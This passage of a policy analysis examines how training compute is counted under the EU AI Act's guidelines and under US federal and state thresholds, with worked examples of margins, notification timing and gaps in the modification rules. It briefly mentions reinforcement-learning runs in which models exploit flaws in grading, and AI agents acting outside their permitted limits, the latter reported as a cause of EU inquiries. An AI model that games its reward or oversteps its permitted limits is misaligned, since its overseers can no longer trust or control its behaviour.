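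The advice may still be right for some distilled models. If a developer prunes a large model before distillation, as Meta did, the student starts with the larger model's parameters, so the larger model's training counts toward the cumulative total, even though a teacher's training would not. For a model pruned from one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this adds 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

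### Failed reinforcement-learning branches

Reinforcement learning often goes wrong, for example when the model learns to exploit a flaw in the grading. The developer then returns to an earlier copy of the model and tries again. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute spent on these discarded branches because it does not contribute to the final model's parameters.

The Commission would probably treat a failed branch the same way, but its list does not include that case. The list includes exploratory research and failed experiments in synthetic data generation, and a failed branch is similar if the developer only learns from it what to change next time.

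The answer may differ if the developer trains several branches. Suppose it starts ten from the same pre-trained model, uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP on each, and releases the one that does best in tests. When a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100 because the other 90 were necessary for the selection. By the same reasoning, all ten branches would count, even though only one updated the released parameters. If pre-training used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP counting one branch and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP counting all ten.

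Some compute from an abandoned branch can also count toward the total. If the developer trains the final model on good answers from that branch, the compute used to generate them counts because they are private synthetic data, but the compute used to update the branch's parameters probably does not. If the developer averages the branch's parameters with those of the successful branch, the compute for those updates counts as well.

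### Data from another firm's model

A provider can pay for access to another company's model through an API, which lets the provider's software send questions and receive answers. The answers are usually not public, so the forward passes that generated them count. The Commission makes no exception for computation on someone else's chips. But the provider doesn't know how many active parameters the model has, and it often doesn't know how much text the model generated before answering.

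The AI Office recognised this problem in its draft and allowed reasonable estimates for data from other firms' models or from third parties, as long as providers documented their method. The final Annex A.1 omits this passage. Providers may still choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%, and must document their assumptions, but they may not be able to achieve that accuracy for a closed model.

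Suppose a provider buys 3 trillion tokens generated by a model with somewhere between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, and has used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for everything else. Generating the tokens took between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is between 8.8 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider cannot narrow that range from its own records.

The Commission exempts "publicly accessible" synthetic data but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers purchased datasets. A dataset that anyone can download for free is exempt. One that anyone can buy might be, and one that a vendor sells only to selected customers probably isn't.

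### How large post-training has become

When pre-training took nearly all the compute, most of these questions had little effect on the total. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office still wrote that pre-training represented the vast majority of cumulative compute for the most advanced models. The available figures vary widely:

| Model | Stages after pre-training | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning | About 1% of pre-training compute |
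| Tülu 405B (2025) | Direct preference optimisation | About 0.001% of the original model's training compute |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | All post-training | About 20% of total compute |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Everything after pre-training | About 6% of chip hours |
| Beam (2026) | Reinforcement learning | About 45–64% of total compute, if utilisation was 5–11% |

Erben and colleagues provide the figures for the first three models. The figure for Llama 3.1 is an educated guess, because they took the number of training steps from Meta's report but had to infer the number of examples per step from the pre-training batch size. The DeepSeek-R1 share is also an outside estimate.

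The Beam figure depends on an assumption about utilisation, but reinforcement learning was almost certainly a major part of the project. It took about 294,000 chip-days, more than twice the roughly 135,000 used for pre-training.

These shares show how far a count of pre-training alone could fall below the cumulative total. A model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would have a total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP with DeepSeek-R1's proportions, and between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 with Beam's. EngGPT2 shows that not every recent developer uses this much compute after pre-training, and five models can't establish a trend. But the two largest shares belong to models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and the counting rules are least clear for that kind of training.

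Generating answers and training on them both count under the Commission's cumulative definition, so Beam would exceed the EU threshold at the higher utilisation.

Failed branches can also matter at this scale. At 5% utilisation, reinforcement learning on Beam's cluster uses about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a week. If a provider had a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and had also abandoned a two-week branch on such a cluster, counting that branch would raise the total to 1.04 × 10^25.

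## What the EU guidelines require of a model near the line

A provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before training it, and what the provider must do next depends on that estimate. For example, two hypothetical providers have both followed the Commission's counting rules. Provider A expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20% below the EU threshold of 10^25, and Provider B expects to use 1.2 × 10^25, which is 20% above it.

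### Before training

The European Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate their cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The reason, given in Recital 112 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that providers reserve computing resources in advance.

A provider whose estimate is above the threshold, such as Provider B, must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. A provider whose estimate is below it, such as Provider A, doesn't notify but has to keep monitoring its compute.

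Provider B must submit its notification well before its model crosses the threshold. If the provider spends its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a constant rate over 60 days, the model passes 10^25 on day 50. The provider must finish its estimate before day 1, so the two-week notification period ends at least five weeks before the crossing.

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Rounding can hide the fact that a model exceeds the threshold. The presumption applies to totals greater than 10^25, but a provider with an estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25. The provider should therefore compare the unrounded estimate with the threshold.

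Erben and colleagues propose notification when the provider commits resources to pre-training. The guidelines set a similar but slightly later deadline, since a provider might reserve chips months before the run and make the required estimate only just before it starts. Erben and colleagues also ask for more clarity about what counts as "reasonable certainty" that a model will exceed the threshold, which the final guidelines don't settle.

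### What the 30% margin allows

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, its overall error is within 30% of the reported estimate. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, R, so the true total can lie anywhere between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. If R is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, that range includes the 10^25 threshold, and the true total could be on either side of it.

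This also makes the margin wider for overestimates than for underestimates. If the true total is exactly 10^25 FLOP, a provider can report as little as 7.7 × 10^24 (23% too low) or as much as 1.43 × 10^25 (43% too high). Two providers with identical models could therefore both comply while reporting figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

A model's estimated compute could fall below the threshold when the true total is as high as 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or above it when the true total is as low as 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

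Because the margin applies to the total, a provider can comply even if its estimate for one part of its compute is very uncertain. For example, the provider described earlier that bought synthetic data from a closed model knew the compute behind that data only to within a factor of ten. But its total was between 8.8 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so a reported figure of 1.0 × 10^25 would be at most 15% off. The provider meets the accuracy standard but doesn't know whether its model exceeds the threshold.

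The guidelines don't specify how confident a provider must be that its error is within 30%. In the earlier example of a hardware-based estimate, the combined errors gave a typical error of 16% in the total. That estimate easily meets the requirement if the 30% refers to a typical error. But if the error must be within 30% about 95% of the time, the provider has to allow for roughly twice the typical error, or 32%, and the estimate narrowly fails.

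Read literally, the rule might let a provider choose a convenient figure. If Provider B's best guess is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it could report 9.3 × 10^24 and point out that its best guess is within 30% of that figure. This would defeat the purpose of the margin, which is to excuse unavoidable imprecision. Provider B's documentation would also show that it considered a higher total more likely.

### Which end of the band decides

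The guidelines say what a provider should do if "the estimated value" does or doesn't meet the threshold. They don't mention the upper or lower end of the margin. The natural reading is that the provider compares its best estimate with 10^25 and ignores the margin, but the choice matters for both hypothetical providers:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported estimate | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
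| True total within the 30% margin | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 |
| Must notify if the reported estimate decides | No | Yes |
| Must notify if the upper end decides | Yes | Yes |
| Must notify if the lower end decides | No | No |
| Chance of exceeding 10^25 if the typical error is 15% | 5% | 87% |
| Chance of exceeding 10^25 if the typical error is 30% | 20% | 71% |

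The last two rows assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

The same paragraph of the guidelines contains a second test, under which a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. This test depends on probability, so its result can differ from that of comparing the estimate with 10^25.

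Provider B has to notify under either test. Provider A probably doesn't, although its 20% chance of crossing the threshold makes this debatable. The tests are more likely to conflict for a provider with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a typical error of 15%. Its estimate is below the threshold, but there is about a 36% chance that its actual compute is above it. Whether that is "reasonably likely" is unclear, so the provider would be safer notifying.

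A standard of reasonable certainty would be more lenient. With an estimate of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the same typical error, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 62%. That is surely "reasonably likely", but few people would call it reasonably certain.

The Act itself refers to the amount of computation used, not to an estimate. Under Article 52(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the two weeks start either when the model meets the requirement or when it becomes known that it will. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so if Provider A's true total turned out to be 1.04 × 10^25, a court could decide that the presumption had applied since the model passed 10^25, even though the provider's estimate was within the permitted margin.

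Provider A would probably not face a fine for an honest error of this kind. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, penalties require an intentional or negligent breach, and a careful, documented estimate would be good evidence against negligence. The provider's defence would be much weaker if it had ignored its own records showing that the model had crossed the threshold.

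### Monitoring below the threshold

Provider A must track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. Suppose it planned to use 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. If it has logged 6.9 × 10^24 when pre-training ends, the expected total rises from 8.0 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24.

The new estimate is higher but more certain. If the logs are accurate to within 5% and the forecast for reinforcement learning to within 30%, the total is at most 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Provider A can now rule out crossing the threshold under its current plan, which it could not do before training.

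If Provider A then decides to extend reinforcement learning to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the expected total becomes 1.02 × 10^25. The two weeks start when it makes that decision, rather than when the extra training is finished, because it then knows that the model will exceed the threshold.

Monitoring continues after release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development by the provider or on its behalf. An updated version is therefore the same model, and the compute used for the update adds to the existing total. If Provider A releases its model at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP a month on updates, the model passes 10^25 FLOP in the eleventh month without another large training run.

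The Commission tells providers to monitor cumulative training compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which would make little sense if the total stopped growing at release. A provider could argue that training after the first release doesn't count, because Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". But each update also takes place before the updated version is deployed.

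Crossing the threshold matters even more to a provider of open-source models. Below the threshold, if the model meets the Commission's conditions on licensing, lack of monetisation and published information, the provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for firms that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. These exemptions end if the model has systemic risk, and the provider must then meet those duties as well as the ones in Article 55.

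### Contesting the presumption

Provider B can argue in its notification that its model does not present systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and will assess whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

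If Provider B notifies before training, it can't test the finished model, so it has to forecast benchmark results, for example by training smaller models and extrapolating from them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, training data, expected use of tools and context length.

The small size of the excess helps Provider B. The Commission says it will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25 and whether that much compute suggests the model is among the most advanced at the time. Provider B's total exceeds the threshold by 20%, which is less than the permitted error in the estimate. Meta used more than three times Provider B's total to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

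The Commission also expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, so the provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should find it easier over time to argue that the model falls below it. But low training compute isn't enough if benchmarks show that the model can compete with the leading ones.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. It can't base this argument on safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address. Safeguards can, however, help the provider fulfil its duty to mitigate risks.

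Presenting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond and see the case file. After a rejection, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that had postponed its risk assessment while waiting would already be late.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A large underestimate of training compute could count as substantially incorrect information, since the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission may also reverse its decision or designate the model later on other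 grounds.

This procedure assesses a model's risk, not whether its training compute exceeds the threshold. If Provider B stops training early and finishes at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute presumption no longer applies, so it doesn't need to prove anything about its model's capabilities. The guidelines set out no procedure for withdrawing a notification in this case. Provider B would presumably send the Commission its corrected total and supporting records.

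### Designation and fines

Provider A can still have systemic-risk duties at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk if it concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

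The systemic-risk duties may apply to Provider A even without a designation, because the Act's test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that it does. A very efficient model could have such capabilities at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

It is less clear whether Provider A would then have to notify. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, providers must notify once a model either meets the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, only compute above the threshold, or a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities, currently triggers the duty. Neither text is legally binding, but the guidelines are more detailed, and the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

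The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can also designate one whose provider failed to notify it as required. In the second case, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide annual turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a provider that discovers late that its model has crossed the threshold has good reason to report it at once.

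The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance, and commitments made under it may reduce a fine. A provider can sign up to the code's commitments for systemic-risk models even if it has no such model. Provider A could do this to prepare, since it can't rule out crossing the threshold based on its estimate.

### Modifying another firm's model

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies a model somebody else trained becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

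The Commission chose a relative criterion because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but expects the number to grow.

The modifying firm's duties depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the firm's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the modification. If it does, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the firm must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

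If the firm can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the firm uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Its training compute | One third of it | Fallback if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's model, without systemic risk | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
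| Provider B's model, with systemic risk | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, if classified as having systemic risk | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is usually stricter than the main rule, and much stricter for Provider A's model. Suppose a firm fine-tunes that model with 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.25% of the original compute and far below the one-third threshold. If Provider A doesn't disclose its total compute and the firm can't estimate it, the firm becomes a provider because it has used three times the fallback value.

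A rough estimate should be enough to avoid this result. If the firm can establish that the original model took between 4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is at least 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 times what the firm used. This range is too wide for the 30% margin, so a strict reader could say the firm has no valid estimate and must use the fallback. Accepting any estimate that settles the question would be more sensible.

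#### Errors in the ratio

The firm needs compute totals for both the modification and the original model, and both can be wrong. If each is accurate to within 30% and the estimated ratio of the first to the second is exactly at the limit of one third, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.18 (0.7 ÷ 1.3 × 1/3) to 0.62 (1.3 ÷ 0.7 × 1/3).

The actual error may be much smaller, because some errors affect both totals equally. If the firm retrains all the parameters and uses the architecture-based method for both figures, the factor of six and the number of parameters cancel out:

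modification ÷ original ≈ tokens used for the modification ÷ tokens used for the original

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a firm modifying it would reach one third of the original training compute at about 5.2 trillion tokens. The firm doesn't need the exact parameter count, which cancels out of the ratio, as does the compute for attention if its training passages are similar in length to the original ones. This shortcut fails if the firm freezes part of the model or uses a lot of reinforcement learning, because the operations per token then differ.

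If the firm estimates its own compute from chip hours and the original model's from parameters and tokens, the errors don't cancel in this way. A firm close to the limit should use the same method for both totals where it can.

#### A gap just below the EU threshold

Under the one-third rule, a modified model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without any provider having to notify. Suppose Provider A trains a model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another firm trains it further using 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25. Under the indicative criterion, the firm doesn't become the provider, because its training used only 30% as much compute as the original. Provider A doesn't have to count the firm's training compute either, because the firm wasn't acting on its behalf.

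If Provider A had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. This gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because further training with up to a third of the original compute can take the total over the threshold.

The Commission could still treat the firm as the provider in an individual case. One third is only an indicative criterion, and the Commission could decide that the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk. If the firm used 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would exceed one third and become the provider. It would also have to notify the Commission, because the compute used to train the reused parameters counts toward its total, which would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

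When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API, it can be unclear which of them modified the model, because the provider usually keeps the parameters on its own servers. The Commission says that control over the parameters may be an important factor, but it leaves the question to be decided case by case.

### From the consultation to the final text

The AI Office consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The consultation text (copy hosted by Open Future, 2025) lists the method for estimating training compute among the main concepts the guidelines were to clarify. The Commission presented a revised version to the member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July.

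The largest numerical change was the tenfold increase in the general-purpose criterion, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) includes in its comparison of the two texts. The European Commission explains that several of its original example models were below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and other non-commercial organisations had trained them only for research, so it decided they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The change also made estimation errors matter less for small research models, most of which are now well below the criterion.

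The Commission did not prescribe a standard method, although Erben and colleagues see a need for one and the Frontier Model Forum had already published the industry's recommendations. Providers can choose their own method, which helps those with incomplete records but makes figures from different providers harder to compare.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the text published in July was formally a draft that the European Commission would adopt after translating it. The Commission's download page now offers the text in all 24 official EU languages.

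The Commission may revise or withdraw the guidelines as it gains enforcement experience or as the technology changes. Rulings by the Court of Justice could also prompt a revision. A provider near the threshold should therefore record which version of the guidelines it used for its estimate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could decide on classification in the year before its enforcement powers began. Providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

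The AI Office can now request a provider's technical documentation and evaluate its models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Documentation is more useful for checking a compute estimate because it must cover the training process, whereas an evaluation of a model's capabilities can't reveal how many operations went into training it.

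The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

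As Mondaq describes them, neither group dealt specifically with compute estimates. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. A company in Provider A's position should therefore be able to show how it concluded that those duties didn't apply.

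According to Mondaq, a provider can face a fine for ignoring a request for information or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. An estimate within the 30% margin shouldn't count as misleading if the provider explains the uncertainty, but presenting it as an exact measurement would be riskier.

The Commission has since concentrated on safety incidents. After AI agents acted outside their permitted limits, it sent formal requests to several companies and began building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

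These investigations don't test whether providers near 10^25 FLOP have counted their training compute correctly. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about compute use.

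Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to check a provider's compute estimate, such as comparing the results of both estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. This could help uncover a model that a provider knowingly did not report. It is less likely to help with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25, because perhaps nobody at the company knows the estimate is wrong.

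## US thresholds and the guidance that came with them

American thresholds are ten times as high as the EU's, and most of the texts that set them include only a sentence or two on how to count compute. Their definitions contain no equivalent of the EU's 30% margin.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

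For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. About 100 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in a month, whereas 10^26 operations would require about 100,000 H100s. A university laboratory could plausibly reach the lower figure, and it might keep much poorer records than a large company.

The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, and developers don't normally count it. They count each paired multiplication and addition in training as two operations. If storing the result counts as a third, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations by the usual convention used 1.05 × 10^26 under the order. The drafters probably didn't intend this result, though it follows from the literal wording.

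The reporting sections contain no estimation method and no mention of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They are also inconsistent about planned runs. Companies had to report "ongoing or planned activities", even if they only intended to develop such a model, but the compute condition referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company about to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have planned activities to report, but its model would not yet meet the compute condition. Companies also had to report how they protected the training process, so the broader reading, which includes planned runs, makes more sense.

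Under a separate provision, the Secretary had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and the cluster had a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not the utilisation. Renting 110,000 H100s for 30 days would give 1.13 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation and 8.5 × 10^25 at 30%.

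The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, so the 10^26 figure was not meant to be permanent. President Trump revoked the order before any update.

### The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have required a company to notify BIS if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations".

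Under a note to this provision, one multiplication combined with one addition, the most common calculation in training, counts as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". The formula 6 × parameters × tokens uses the same convention, which rules out counting assignments separately. The proposal gives no other counting rules and no margin of error.

BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples. But the threshold applied to a run rather than a model. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither run would exceed 10^26 by itself. Because BIS gave "training" and "training run" the same definition, it is unclear whether the developer would have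 had to add the two amounts together.

The computation used to generate synthetic data is easier to classify. It doesn't seem to fit the definition, because neither the model writing the data nor the new model is learning at that point.

The proposal clearly covered planned runs. In a notification due on 15 April, a company would have listed everything planned until 15 October. If it expected a run to use 9 × 10^25 operations and decided in June to extend it to 1.05 × 10^26, it would have reported this on 15 July. In the EU, a provider that learns its model will cross the threshold has only two weeks to report it.

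Reporting a run that turned out to be smaller would have created a minor but lasting burden, because after any notification, a company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

BIS also specified that the threshold for computing clusters refers to peak speed "without sparsity", but it didn't say which number format to use. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, while half as many reach it in dense 8-bit arithmetic.

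At the time, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked.

### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced export controls on model weights (a model's parameters). The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted models with openly published weights.

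This control applied at 10^26 "or more" operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The other American texts use "greater than", but nobody can estimate training compute precisely enough for the difference to matter.

Models derived from open weights had their own threshold, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations, whichever was higher. A firm that trained an open model further with 2 × 10^25 operations would have stayed below it, however large the original was. A firm that used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations on a very large original would have needed an estimate of the original developer's training compute, as under the EU's one-third rule. The main threshold could also move, because it depended on which models other developers had published.

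The licence requirement applied to existing weights, so planning a training run didn't trigger it. But some foreign buyers of advanced chips had to certify that they would not give certain outside customers enough computing access "to train an AI model" above the threshold. These buyers would have had to estimate in advance how much training compute a customer could get from their chips.

Exporters didn't have to comply with the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS has since listed the rescission in the federal regulatory agenda (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

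### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all apply to "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The wording comes almost directly from the revoked executive order. All three also place additional duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

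The state laws, unlike the executive order, explicitly include later training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the California total as cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The statute lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations before release would therefore pass 10^26 in the fourth month after release if its developer used 3 × 10^24 operations a month on updates.

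The amended New York law also counts compute from the original training run and later training, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois total includes the original run and "any material modifications to a preceding foundation model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The word "material" could matter for a model that its developer updates often. An update that uses 1% of the original compute may not seem material, but twelve of them add 12%. A developer that left out each update because it was small could miss that the model had crossed the threshold.

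California's law can apply as soon as training starts. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations for it. New York's law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" such a model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On that wording, a developer becomes subject to New York's law only once it has used more than 10^26 operations.

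The California definition also protects firms that adapt other companies' models. If a start-up fine-tunes an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, the resulting model is still above the threshold, but the start-up has used only a tiny part of that compute, so it is not a frontier developer. New York's law also excludes firms that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

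This leaves a gap like the one in the EU guidelines. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company has used more than 10^26, so neither seems to be a frontier developer under California's law.

New York's approach was originally different because the first version of its RAISE Act also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). At $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so that version could have covered models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it,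 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A standard counting method would help with all of these. But the department can only make recommendations, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act.

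The California legislature also expected the definition to become outdated in another way. It acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### An estimate of 9 × 10^25

A best estimate of 9 × 10^25 operations is 10% below the state thresholds of 10^26. If the estimate's typical error is 15% and follows a normal distribution, there is about a 23% chance that the true total is above the thresholds. If the typical error is 5%, the chance is about 1%.

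In the EU, a provider can point to the 30% margin if its careful estimate turns out to be wrong. The state definitions refer to the computing power used and contain no provision for reasonable estimates. According to the California State Assembly, the cost condition in California's vetoed SB 1047 used the market price of cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The bill had no such phrase for the number of operations.

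The developer also has to choose a counting convention, which can matter more than measurement error. Suppose the simple formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gave an estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Including attention might add 7%, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, and bring the total to 9.6 × 10^25. If the developer recomputed all activations, counting that work would add another third of the original estimate, for a total of about 1.26 × 10^26. The EU guidelines exclude recomputation. The state definitions don't mention it, though the developer certainly used that computing power in training.

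The lack of a prescribed method also helps the developer, because it can defend any common industry convention. Most published totals leave out recomputation, so a court might well accept one that does. But the developer should choose its convention before it knows the result and use it for all its models, because switching methods when a model gets close to 10^26 would look like an attempt to avoid the law.

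Alternatively, the developer could treat the model as covered. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the duties that follow, so the second conditions in these laws matter.

### Costs and revenue as second conditions

| Text | Second condition | Relation to the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
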